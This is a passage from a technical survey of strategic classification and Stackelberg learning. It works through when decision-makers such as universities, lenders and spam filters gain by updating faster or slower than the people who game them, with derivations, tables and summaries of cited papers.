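A rough estimate of that effect would take the university part of the way to 0.590. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) studies leaders who act on a guess about how others will react, and shows that a leader's loss differs from its loss at the Stackelberg equilibrium by at most a constant times the distance between the strategies chosen in the two cases. If the university guesses that each unit of weight adds $g$ units of inflation, and otherwise observes inflation correctly, it settles where $1-\theta=(1+g)\theta^3$. The correct guess, $g=1$, gives 0.590, and $g=0$ gives the stable weight. Setting $g=1-\kappa$ gives the equation for short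 epochs, so updating before students have finished responding has the same effect as underestimating their response.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences in which a fast follower tracks the bias in the leader's risk estimates, and the two converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The designer of such a system controls both learners and can set both step sizes, whereas a bank or university can set only its own.

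### Competing to be slower

In their theorems, Zrnic and colleagues treat the agents' pace as fixed and let the decision-maker choose how often to update in response. They assume the decision-maker can estimate that pace, for example by monitoring how quickly its data drift. A platform with many kinds of users may not have a single pace to estimate. A spam filter retrained once a day updates faster than a spammer who rewrites messages every month but slower than one who tests new wordings every hour.

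Agents may also choose how often they update, which creates a further game over who updates less often. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other to settle, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that this could prevent any interaction at all. If both prefer the same order of play, as they can when agents gain from leading and the decision-maker gains from following, their choices don't conflict. If both would rather follow, each tries to update more often than the other.

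An institution can commit by making a promise as well as by waiting. A university that publishes its formula and promises to keep it for five years counts as a slow updater, provided that applicants believe the promise. A company can also change some rules quickly and others slowly. Uber's algorithm changed fares within minutes, which let drivers lead, but its rules about deactivating accounts stayed the same from night to night. When the Boston drivers used the algorithm against the company, Uber turned to those rules, and the drivers had to respond to them.

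## Who gains when the decision-maker updates faster

A decision-maker who updates faster than the agents lets them lead. Zrnic and colleagues found problems in which both sides gain from this, although giving up the lead looks like a loss because most research on strategic classification assumes that the decision-maker leads. In other models of lending, lenders have good reason to keep the lead.

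### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Suppose the agents gain exactly what the decision-maker loses, so that $R=-L$. This is a zero-sum game, and in such a game

$$\max_\mu\min_\theta L(\mu,\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_\mu L(\mu,\theta).$$

The left side is the decision-maker's loss if it follows, and the right side is its loss if it leads. The inequality holds because, for any action $\mu'$ and any model $\theta'$, the lowest loss any model has against $\mu'$ is at most $L(\mu',\theta')$, which is at most the highest loss any action can cause $\theta'$. This includes the pair made up of the agents' best action when they lead and the decision-maker's best model when it leads. The decision-maker therefore never does worse by following than by leading, and the same argument works for the agents.

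Suppose a spammer has two wordings and a filter can block only one of them. Whoever moves first loses, because the other side can see the choice and adapt. The advantage of following disappears if the leader can randomise. A filter that commits to blocking each wording half the time stops half the spam on average, and it would stop no more by following a spammer who randomises in the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the order of play does not matter in any zero-sum game where the leader can commit to a random choice.

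It also cites a result for games that are not zero-sum: a leader who can commit to a random choice does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. This compares leading only with simultaneous play, so following could be better still. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum. If students inflate their test results less, they save effort and the university gets better data, so both sides may prefer the same order of play. Which order that is depends on the particular losses.

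### A regression in which both sides gain

Zrnic and colleagues start with linear regression. In its simplest form, the decision-maker predicts an outcome $y$ from one feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and without gaming $y=x$. The prediction is $\theta x$. Agents want a high prediction and can shift their feature by any amount up to a budget $B$ at no cost. With half the squared error as the decision-maker's loss, the two sides' losses are

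$$L(\mu,\theta)=\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2\mu^2,\qquad R(\mu,\theta)=-\theta\mu.$$

Let $B=2$. If the decision-maker leads with a positive weight, agents use their whole budget, so the deployed loss is $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+2\theta^2$. This is lowest at $\theta=0.2$, where the decision-maker's loss is 0.40 and the agents' loss is $-0.40$.

If the agents lead with a shift of $\mu$, the decision-maker responds with a weight of $1/(1+\mu^2)$. The agents' loss is then

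$$-\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2},$$

which is lowest at $\mu=1$. They use only half their budget, and the decision-maker raises its weight to 0.5. Its loss falls to 0.25 and theirs to $-0.50$. A shift of 2 would have given the agents the same $-0.40$ as before, because twice the shift at a weight of 0.2 is worth less than a shift of 1 at a weight of 0.5.

| Budget | Decision-maker's loss if it leads | Decision-maker's loss if agents lead | Agents' loss if the decision-maker leads | Agents' loss if they lead |
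|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

For budgets up to 1, it makes no difference who leads. Agents who lead want to shift by 1, so with a smaller budget they use all of it, as they do when they follow. Above 1, a larger budget hurts agents who follow, because the decision-maker expects them to use it and trusts the feature less. Agents who lead can avoid this loss of trust by shifting by only 1.

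The general result covers any number of uncorrelated features with variance 1, a vector of true coefficients $\beta$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the outcome. If the decision-maker leads, the losses are

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{\|\beta\|^2B^2}{2(1+B^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad-\frac{\|\beta\|B}{1+B^2}.$$

If the agents lead, $\min(1,B)$ replaces $B$ in both formulas. Noise adds the same amount to the decision-maker's loss in either order, so it does not affect which order is better.

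Two features of this model limit what a real decision-maker can learn from it. First, as in the university example, a constant term would remove the effect of the shift, whoever leads. Second, agents who follow use their whole budget however small the weight is, so the decision-maker cannot discourage them by lowering the weight slightly. The weight of 0.2 is therefore also the best response to a shift of 2, which makes it a stable model. Retraining would reach it in one step from any weight except 0, so leading gives the decision-maker no advantage over retraining.

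### Classification when only unqualified people move

Zrnic and colleagues' second problem is logistic regression, where the model estimates each person's probability of being qualified. Only unqualified people can move, again by up to $B$ and without penalty. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the original data.

For the decision-maker, the proof resembles the zero-sum argument. An unqualified person with a higher score always increases the decision-maker's loss, so the agents' best response to any model is also the worst response from the decision-maker's point of view. Let $\mu_A$ be the agents' choice when they lead. For every model $\theta$,

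$$L(\mu_A,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_A))\le L(\mu_A,\theta)\le\max_\mu L(\mu,\theta)=L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta).$$

The left side is the decision-maker's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads with $\theta$. Following is therefore at least as good as leading with any model.

Agents who lead can always choose the shift they would have made as followers. As in the regression, the decision-maker's best commitment is also its best response to that shift, so it would deploy the same model and the agents would have the same loss. Leading therefore can't leave the agents worse off, because they would choose a different shift only if it lowered their loss.

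This result allows the two orders to be equally good. Zrnic and colleagues ran simulations with each order of play, which show when the outcomes differ. In the first set, qualified people had an average feature value of 2 and unqualified people an average of −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. When the budget was 2 and 10% or 50% of people were qualified, both sides clearly did better if the agents led. With 90% qualified, or with a budget of 1, the two equilibria coincided, probably because when few people can move, their shift has little effect on the model, so they gain little by holding back.

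In the second set, moving had a quadratic cost, as it does for the university's students, and people had two features. With a cost coefficient of 1, both sides did better when the agents led, at every share of qualified people tested. With a coefficient of 20, this benefit was smaller and disappeared when 90% of people were qualified. These results matter more for the theory than those of the first set, because the theory's proofs cover only agents with a fixed budget.

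The agents' loss in the logistic models measures only what people gain by moving and what moving costs them. It leaves out how the order of play affects qualified people, who do not move.

### The university and its students

The university's problem also has a quadratic cost, and the gain can be calculated exactly. The table uses $c=1$ and half the squared error, to match the regression above, so the university's losses are half those in earlier sections. The students' loss is the average cost of inflation minus what it adds to their scores.

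| | University's loss | Students' loss | Students' spending on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable weight | 0.159 | −0.233 | 0.233 |
| University leads | 0.145 | −0.174 | 0.174 |
| Students lead | 0.097 | −0.275 | 0.121 |

Both sides do best when the students lead. The university gains a little by leading instead of retraining, but the students lose more than it gains.

Both sides gain when the students lead because the students limit their inflation first, so the university can safely trust the test more. When the university leads, it sets a weight of 0.590, lower than current data justify, to discourage inflation. If students kept their inflation at the level they choose under that weight while the university refitted, the weight would rise to 0.742, the university's loss would fall to 0.129, and the students' loss would fall to −0.264. But students who follow would respond to the higher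 weight with more inflation, so a university that leads cannot achieve these lower losses.

The gain is larger when gaming is easier. With $c=0.25$, if the university follows instead of leading, its loss falls from 0.308 to 0.178 and the students' loss falls from −0.159 to −0.410.

Not every student gains. If true results are normally distributed, about 32% of students would be better off with the university leading.

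Students acting separately do not hold back, so a university that updates faster than they do ends at the stable weight and does slightly worse than if it led. The university does better by following than by leading only if the students' restraint raises the weight above 0.711, which would take a coordinated group of about 55% of them.

### A lender that does better by leading

The lender with a single cutoff has no such reason to follow, because it makes no errors when it commits to 0.7.

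Applicants who lead together could make the lender worse off. Suppose the unqualified applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 each raise their score by 0.1, spreading them evenly among the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6. Half the applicants at each of these scores are now qualified, so the lender cannot reduce its errors by raising the cutoff from 0.5. If a few of the unqualified applicants keep their original scores, raising the cutoff would increase errors. The lender accepts 60% of applicants and is wrong about 10% of all applicants. The value of acceptance minus spending averages 0.55 per applicant, compared with 0.40 under the cutoff of 0.7.

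The logistic regression proof does not apply here because qualified applicants respond too. Their move up to 0.7 helps the lender tell them apart from unqualified applicants, so the applicants' best response is far from the lender's worst case. Zrnic and colleagues studied preferences over the order of play only in linear and logistic regression, with agents whose benefit is linear in their score. They call for work to find general conditions under which leading or following is better.

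### Lenders and borrowers who copy success

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) found in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* that faster retraining can hurt lenders. They model one large population of lenders and another of borrowers, in which everyone gradually copies what has worked for others.

Each lender is either moderate or strict. Good borrowers would repay a loan, and they can leave their application unchanged or adapt it at a cost. Bad borrowers would not repay, and they can either fake a better application or improve. Improving costs more than faking but makes them able to repay.

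| | Good, unchanged | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, and loses money | Accepts |
| Strict lender | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In the main test of speed, 85% of borrowers are good. A lender gains 20 from a loan if the borrower repays it, loses 50 if the borrower defaults, and gets nothing from a rejection. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, adapting or improving costs 5, and faking costs 1.

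The populations change according to the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. A strategy spreads if it earns more than its population's average and shrinks if it earns less. If a share $x_i$ of lenders uses strategy $i$, with payoff $f_i$, and the average payoff of all lenders is $\bar f$, then

$$\dot x_i=r\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f),$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time. The number $r$ is the lenders' speed relative to the borrowers', whose equations are the same but without $r$. Let $x$ be the share of lenders who are moderate, $y$ the share of good borrowers who leave their application unchanged, and $z$ the share of bad borrowers who fake. With the payoffs above, the equations become

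$$\dot x=r\,x(1-x)(3+17y-10.5z),$$

$$\dot y=y(1-y)(50x-45),\qquad \dot z=4z(1-z).$$

Faking always spreads among bad borrowers, because moderate lenders accept both those who fake and those who improve, while strict lenders reject both. Improving therefore costs more without making a loan more likely. Good borrowers stop adapting their applications once more than 90% of lenders are moderate. When good borrowers leave their applications unchanged, strict lenders turn them away, so moderate lenders do better.

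The populations can settle in two states. In the first, every lender is strict, good borrowers adapt, and bad borrowers fake without success. Lenders earn an average of 17 per applicant, but all good borrowers bear the cost of an adaptation they should not need. In the second, every lender is moderate, good borrowers avoid that cost, bad borrowers fake successfully, and lenders earn only 9.5. The second state is stable only if more than 71% of borrowers are good, a threshold that depends on the lender's gain and loss per loan.

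The speed $r$ multiplies the whole equation for lenders, so it does not change where the populations can settle. It does change each state's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to that state. Couto and colleagues estimated the size of each basin by solving the equations from 8,000 evenly spaced starting points. When lenders and borrowers adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to the state in which lenders earn less, compared with 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

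More profitable loans had a similar effect. At equal speeds, the share rose from 15% to 30% when the gain from a repaid loan was raised from 10 to 20. Higher profits make moderate lending more attractive even though it leaves lenders open to faking.

### Why speed works against these lenders

Once all bad borrowers fake, the outcome depends on whether lenders or good borrowers change faster. Moderate lending spreads as long as more than 44% of good borrowers leave their applications unchanged, but good borrowers keep switching to adapting theirs until more than 90% of lenders are moderate.

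Suppose half the lenders are moderate and 80% of good borrowers leave their application unchanged. At first, moderate lending spreads while more good borrowers begin to adapt. If lenders update slowly, the share of unchanged applications falls below 44% before moderate lenders reach 90%. Strict lending then pays better and takes over. If lenders update more than about 3.5 times as fast as borrowers, moderate lenders reach 90% first, good borrowers stop adapting, and lenders end up earning less than they would with strict lending.

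The direction of this effect depends on the costs. If all bad borrowers already fake, extremely slow lenders end up moderate from 10% of starting points, and extremely fast ones from 56%. If adapting cost good borrowers 45 instead of 5, they would stop adapting once just 10% of lenders were moderate. Speed would then help the lenders, because extremely slow ones would end up moderate from 90% of starting points and extremely fast ones still from 56%.

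Biologists have found the same dependence on details in species that benefit each other. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, show that a fast-adapting species can become highly cooperative while a slowly evolving partner gives little in return. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, model two species whose members are either generous or selfish, using replicator equations that run at a different speed for each species. When individuals interact in pairs and one species evolves at an eighth of the other's speed, most starting points leave the slower species selfish and the faster one generous. In their example with groups of 20, the faster species usually gains instead. The speeds do not affect the points where the populations can settle, but group size moves the unstable point between the two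 basins of attraction. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* finds that adding a large enough reward to such a group game can move the advantage back to the slower species.

### Cycles when strict lenders explain rejections

Couto and colleagues also study algorithmic recourse, where a lender tells rejected applicants what they could change to get a loan. In their version, strict lenders offer this advice and accept bad borrowers who follow it and truly improve, but still detect fakes. In this test, half of borrowers are good, a repaid loan earns the lender 10, and the other payoffs are unchanged.

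Two kinds of outcome are possible. If every strategy starts with an equal share of its population, about 65% of lenders end up strict, all good borrowers adapt and all bad borrowers improve. If 85% of lenders start out moderate and only 10% of bad borrowers fake, the populations cycle. Good borrowers stop adapting, and the equations for the other two groups become

$$\dot x=r\,x(1-x)(5-25z),\qquad \dot z=z(1-z)(50x-46).$$

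When more than 92% of lenders are moderate, bad borrowers gain more by faking than by improving, so faking spreads. Once more than 20% of bad borrowers fake, strict lenders earn more than moderate ones and become more common. Improving then becomes the better choice for bad borrowers, faking declines, and moderate lenders become more common again. Over a full cycle, an average of 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of bad borrowers fake.

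Couto and colleagues consider the cycles more favourable than the settled outcome, since good borrowers no longer pay to adapt and most bad borrowers still improve. But in the model, lenders earn an average of 4 per applicant over a cycle, compared with 10 when everyone adapts or improves. Good borrowers' average payoff rises only from 45 to 46. When lenders update faster, these averages stay the same but more starting points lead to cycles, so speed hurts lenders here too.

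Better detection changes the outcome more than faster updating does. If moderate lenders can detect every fake, 96% of starting points lead to a state where all lenders are moderate, good borrowers don't have to adapt and bad borrowers improve. Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection unrealistic, so they also study recourse.

### Why the two results differ

Couto and colleagues note that their finding partly differs from that of Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest this may be because they model many lenders instead of one. A single lender can change how borrowers behave by committing to a strict cutoff, but one lender among many cannot. If all lenders are moderate and one becomes strict, good borrowers still have no reason to adapt, so the strict lender rejects them all and its earnings fall from 9.5 to 0. If every lender became strict and borrowers had time to respond, each lender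 would earn 17.

The borrowers in this model do not anticipate anything either. They copy strategies that are currently successful, whereas the theorem about fast decision-makers assumes agents who learn to take into account how the decision-maker will react. Slow borrowers therefore do not lead deliberately, and speed affects only how likely each outcome is. Even when lenders update five times as fast as borrowers, 48% of starting points lead to the state that lenders prefer.

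But the payoffs would create a conflict even with one lender and borrowers who plan together. A lender who led would be strict and earn 17. Borrowers who led would leave good applications unchanged and fake the bad ones, because the lender would still do best by accepting everyone, earning 9.5. Making lenders faster favours the outcome that borrowers would choose as leaders, which fits the principle that the slower player leads. The university gains from following because students who lead choose to inflate less, but these borrowers have no reason to hold back, since with so many good applicants a lender accepts the fakes rather than turn the good ones away.

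## Agents who learn, plan ahead or cannot see the classifier

Applicants to a university often know last year's cutoff but not this year's, and a bank may keep its scoring rule secret. Most guarantees for learning the best commitment assume that people see the current classifier and respond to it as well as they can. The result changes if people must guess the classifier, want to influence the next one, or are still learning what works.

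### When the classifier is hidden

Shao and colleagues assume that people judge a hidden classifier by the ones before it. Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if the classifier in round $t$ accepts features $x$, and 0 if it rejects them. People estimate their chance of acceptance at $x$ as

$$\tilde h_t(x)=\frac{h_{t-1}(x)+m\,h_{t-2}(x)+m^2\,h_{t-3}(x)+\dots}{1+m+m^2+\dots},$$

where the sums go back to the first round and $m$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember. They then move to the point within reach that has the highest estimate. If $m$ is close to 0, they respond only to the last classifier. If it is close to 1, every past classifier counts about equally.

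The model leaves out costs, but adding those from the lender example shows that secrecy can delay applicants' response to a new cutoff. Suppose the lender has used a cutoff of 0.50 for many rounds and switches to 0.70 without telling anyone. After $n$ rounds at 0.70, applicants still give the old cutoff a weight of $m^n$. Someone who starts at 0.6 expects to be accepted with probability $m^n$ by staying put, and with certainty by moving to 0.70 at a cost of 0.5. With $m=0.9$, moving looks worthwhile only after seven rounds.

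In general, qualified applicants who start below $0.5+0.2m^n$ stay where they are, and the lender wrongly rejects them. With $m=0.9$, its error rate is 20% in the first round, 18% in the second and 16.2% in the third, and its total errors over time equal ten rounds at 20%. It would have made no errors if it had announced the new cutoff. Unqualified applicants lose too, because some of them keep paying to reach 0.50, where the lender now rejects them.

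Shao and colleagues prove that hiding a classifier can greatly increase mistakes in general. A deterministic learner who publishes its classifier can keep its mistakes to about $Dk$, where, as before, $D$ is the Littlestone dimension and $k$ the largest number of moves open to anyone. Let $j$ be the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same point, and let $N$ be the number of classifiers. With a hidden classifier, the guarantee becomes

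$$\min\left\{\frac{D\,k\,j\,\log(kj)}{1-m},\;N\right\},$$

ignoring constants. The factor $1/(1-m)$ is roughly how long people take to forget old classifiers. In one example with $k=j=2$, a learner who publishes its classifier makes a single mistake. A deterministic learner who hides it makes on the order of $1/(1-m)$ mistakes, or $N$ if that is smaller.

The factor $j$ comes from people who have no chance of acceptance. If they can see this, they stay put, and the learner finds out where they started. Suppose people at three outer points can all move to a central point, and only those at one outer point are qualified. A learner who openly rejects everyone will see a qualified person at their true position. If the classifier is hidden, that person may move to the centre because it looks as good as anywhere else, and the learner can't tell which outer point they came from. The factor $j$ is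 unavoidable in some problems where people remember only the last classifier. Whether both factors can apply in full at once is an open question.

The upper bound combines two methods. One keeps each classifier until it has made $\lceil\ln 3/\ln(1/m)\rceil+1$ mistakes, which is 12 for $m=0.9$. By then, older classifiers have at most a third of the weight in people's estimates, so anyone who can reach an accepted point moves to one. The other method accepts every point that any remaining classifier would accept, and after each wrong acceptance it drops the classifiers that would have made the same error. It has therefore accepted the correct classifier's accepted points in every past round, so old classifiers don't mislead the people who should be accepted. This method makes at most $2N$ mistakes.

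All these results assume that some classifier is right about everyone, which leaves little to gain from secrecy. Secrecy can help when even the best commitment performs badly. For the university with $c=0.25$, the best commitment has a loss of 0.617. If students respond to last year's weight and the university secretly alternates between weights of 0 and 1, its loss is 1 in years when it ignores the test and 0 in years when it uses it, because students who saw a weight of 0 did not inflate their results. The average loss is 0.5, but this works only until students notice the pattern.

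### Agents who experiment

People may also use a learning algorithm to decide where to move. Shao and colleagues show that the number of mistakes can then grow without limit, even with only two classifiers to choose between. In their example, people at the middle of three points can move left or right. One classifier accepts only the left point, and the other accepts only the right.

Suppose the decision-maker knows that the right-hand point is correct and accepts only that point from the start. Qualified people start in the middle and use $\varepsilon$-greedy, an algorithm that usually repeats the best option so far but tries a random one with a small probability, often set to $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ rounds. With 10,000 people, about 100 experiment. Two thirds of those end up in the middle or on the left, so the decision-maker wrongly rejects about 67 qualified people. With a million people,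 it wrongly rejects about 667.

Multiplicative weights, another common algorithm, makes an option's probability grow exponentially with its past success. It is slow to change direction, which causes mistakes. In the first half of the game, everyone starts in the middle, so the decision-maker can't tell which classifier is correct. The adversary then chooses as the correct point whichever of the two has been favoured less so far. People need about $\sqrt T$ rounds to change their habits, and the decision-maker makes at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ mistakes. The error rate still falls towards zero as $T$ grows, so this result may matter less to a lender than its wording suggests. But total mistakes no longer have the fixed limits that hold when people best-respond.

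### Agents who plan ahead

A consultant who advises loan applicants every year has a reason to care about the lender's next cutoff, unlike somebody who applies for only one loan. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who accept a loss now to mislead the decision-maker's learning algorithm. Its example is a tutoring school that prepares students for exams.

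Suppose one consultant decides for all unqualified applicants and wants to maximise their total gain. The lender uses a cutoff of 0.50 for one round, estimates how far people can move from the gap in scores just below it, and then sets a permanent cutoff. If the consultant lets clients respond as usual, those between 0.30 and 0.50 move up to 0.50, for a gain of 0.1 averaged over the whole population. The lender sees the gap and raises the cutoff to 0.70, so the clients gain nothing in later rounds. If the consultant instead keeps all clients where they are in the first round, the lender concludes that nobody games and stays at 0.50, and the clients gain 0.1 in every later round.

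Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which can represent the chance that the consultant is still in business in the next round. With $\gamma=0.9$, the later gains are worth $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.9$ today, nine times what the consultant gives up.

The lender can remove this incentive by acting on its observations later. Suppose it stays at 0.50 for $w$ rounds before using what it learned in the first. The clients can gain 0.1 in each round of the wait whatever they did at the start, so holding back affects only the gains after it. These are worth

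$$0.1\times\frac{0.9^w}{1-0.9}=0.9^w.$$

With a wait of 22 rounds, this is 0.098, less than the 0.1 the consultant loses by holding back, so the consultant does better by letting clients respond normally. But the lender has a 20% error rate during those 22 rounds. If the consultant had $\gamma=0.99$, the lender would have to wait 459 rounds.

Haghtalab and colleagues use the same reasoning for any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. If an action cannot influence the decision-maker for $w$ rounds, its later effects are worth at most $\gamma^w/(1-\gamma)$, so no agent gives up more than that now. To keep this amount below $\epsilon$, a sufficient wait is

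$$w=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is 70 rounds.

Agents may still make sacrifices smaller than $\epsilon$, and even these can distort the data. A student who gives up 0.01 in the university's problem with $c=1$ can move their test result 0.14 away from their best response, because small departures from an optimum reduce the payoff very little. A decision-maker therefore needs a tiny $\epsilon$, but the wait grows only logarithmically as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to one in ten billion lengthens the wait from 70 rounds to 254.

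Updating only every $w$ rounds is not enough, because an agent who acts in the last round before an update influences the next model immediately. One solution is to learn only from the first round of each batch. Another is to run two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches, so that each learns from its last batch while the other is in use. This at most doubles the regret.

For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues run $w$ copies of the random-perturbation method in turn, and each copy learns only from its own rounds. Since each copy has regret proportional to $(T/w)^{3/4}$, the total is proportional to

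$$w\,(T/w)^{3/4}=w^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

Waiting 254 rounds increases the regret only about fourfold. The guarantee requires the decision-maker to know $\gamma$ and assumes that honest agents never change their features. The paper's methods for an unknown $\gamma$ cover pricing and security games but not classification.

### Exploiting a learner

The decision-maker can plan ahead too. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a leader can gain against a follower who uses a no-regret algorithm. They call the leader's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium the Stackelberg value. The leader can always get arbitrarily close to it if none of the follower's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some alternative. To do this, the leader repeats its best commitment, changed slightly so that the desired response is strictly better for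 the follower than any other. Any no-regret learner then plays that response in almost every round.

With some learners the leader can do much better. The table adapts their example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower's best response is Middle, and the leader gets −2. If the leader commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, however the follower responds. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

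Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the follower always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds, and the follower settles on Left, which gives the leader 0. By then, Left would have earned the follower a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500. The leader then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round and falls behind Right within six rounds. Middle gains 1 per round, but it starts so far behind that it catches up with Right only at the end of the game. The follower therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds. The leader earns 2 in each of them, which averages to almost 1 per round over the whole game.

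The same plan works against every mean-based learner, such as multiplicative weights. A mean-based learner rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly below another's. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) note in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that later work, including *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, also found gains that grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The follower in this example has almost no external regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned it noticeably more than it got. But it would have earned 1 more in each of about 495 rounds by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the learner's total with what it would have earned if it had replaced each action, every time it used that action, with the best single alternative.

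Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret approaches zero, the leader cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Suppose the learner often plays some action $b$, and the leader's mix of actions in those rounds is $\alpha_b$. If another action had been clearly better against $\alpha_b$, the learner would have swap regret. So $b$ is almost a best response to $\alpha_b$, and the leader could have obtained the same average payoff by committing to $\alpha_b$. That payoff is at most the Stackelberg value, and the same holds for every other action the learner plays often.

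A learner with only two actions has this protection automatically. Its only swaps are to always play the first action, to always play the second, or to exchange them. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so low external regret implies low swap regret.

In a zero-sum game, the leader also cannot gain a fixed amount per round, because the learner's regret limits the leader's gain. The leader can still gain by exploiting the learner's slow reactions, and the total can be on the order of $\sqrt T$, or about 100 over 10,000 rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare the leader to a penalty taker who knows how the goalkeeper learns from past kicks. They show that random noise in the learner's payoff estimates does not generally remove this gain.

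Finding the best way to exploit a learner is hard in general. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the leader knows exactly how the learner works and can randomise. In their proof, the leader must prepare an option before benefiting from it, and preparing some options spoils others. Choosing which to prepare is as hard as finding a large set of nodes in a network with no links between them. The problem is much easier in zero-sum games, where a leader who best-responds to the learner's current behaviour in each round gets within the learner's regret of the optimum.

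These results apply most directly to agents who repeatedly choose from the same actions, such as a spammer with a fixed set of wordings. Shao and colleagues point out that in strategic classification the possible moves usually differ from one person to the next, so the standard definitions of regret don't apply. Learners can also use a regret budget they set themselves to act against a leader's exploration, a case considered in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025).

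The bank can also be the learner, for example when it uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm to choose among a fixed set of classifiers. An organised group of applicants who understand the algorithm could then act as the leader and, in some games, get more than they would in the agents' equilibrium.

### When both sides learn from noisy results

In the work discussed so far, at least one side knows its own payoffs. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs in which both sides have to learn them, such as a recommender system and its user. The leader acts first, the follower sees the action and responds, and each observes only its own payoff, with random noise. The paper examines whether both sides can earn close to their Stackelberg equilibrium payoffs.

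In the worst case, they cannot. The table adapts an example for 10,000 rounds and noise with a standard deviation of 1. It lists the leader's average payoff first.

| Leader's action | Follower replies X | Follower replies Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.01 | 0.2, and either 0 or 0.02 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the unknown payoff is 0, the follower's best reply to A is X, so the equilibrium gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.01. If it is 0.02, the follower's best reply to A is Y, so the leader does better with B, and the equilibrium gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. Even 10,000 trials would leave a standard error of 0.01, so the players cannot reliably tell which case they are in. Each round of A leaves the follower almost 0.6 below its equilibrium payoff in the second case, and each round of B leaves the leader 0.1 below its own in the first. However they divide the rounds,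 at least one player falls well short of its equilibrium payoff in at least one case. Longer games don't help, because the gap between the two possible payoffs can be made small enough that the players still can't reliably tell the cases apart.

The difficulty is that a tiny difference to the follower makes a large difference to the leader. Donahue and colleagues therefore lower the benchmark to allow for small errors. Let $v_1(a,b)$ be the leader's average payoff, and let $B_\epsilon(a)$ contain every reply to $a$ that costs the follower at most $\epsilon$ compared with its best one. The leader's new benchmark is

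$$\min_{\epsilon}\;\Big(\max_a\;\min_{b\in B_\epsilon(a)} v_1(a,b)+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ can be anything up to a chosen tolerance. In the first case of the example, a follower who is allowed an error of 0.01 might answer A with Y, so the leader can count on only 0.5, from B. Its benchmark falls from 0.6 to 0.51. The follower's benchmark allows for the leader's errors in a similar way, and in the second case it falls from 0.6 to 0.03. If the leader always plays B and the follower replies with X, neither is more than 0.01 short in either case. The new benchmark is thus achievable, but it promises the follower very little.

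Two learners approach even this benchmark more slowly than a single learner usually would. Donahue and colleagues give algorithms with a regret of about $T^{2/3}$ for both players, and prove that no pair of algorithms can do better in general. The lower bound uses a similar table in which the two cases differ by about $\delta=T^{-1/3}$. Telling the cases apart takes about $1/\delta^2$ trials of a reply that lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.5 each time. Without those trials, one player loses about $\delta$ per round. For a million rounds, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the loss is on the order of 10,000 either way. A single learner's regret would be on the order of $\sqrt T$, or 1,000, because it never has to test an option that is clearly bad for it.

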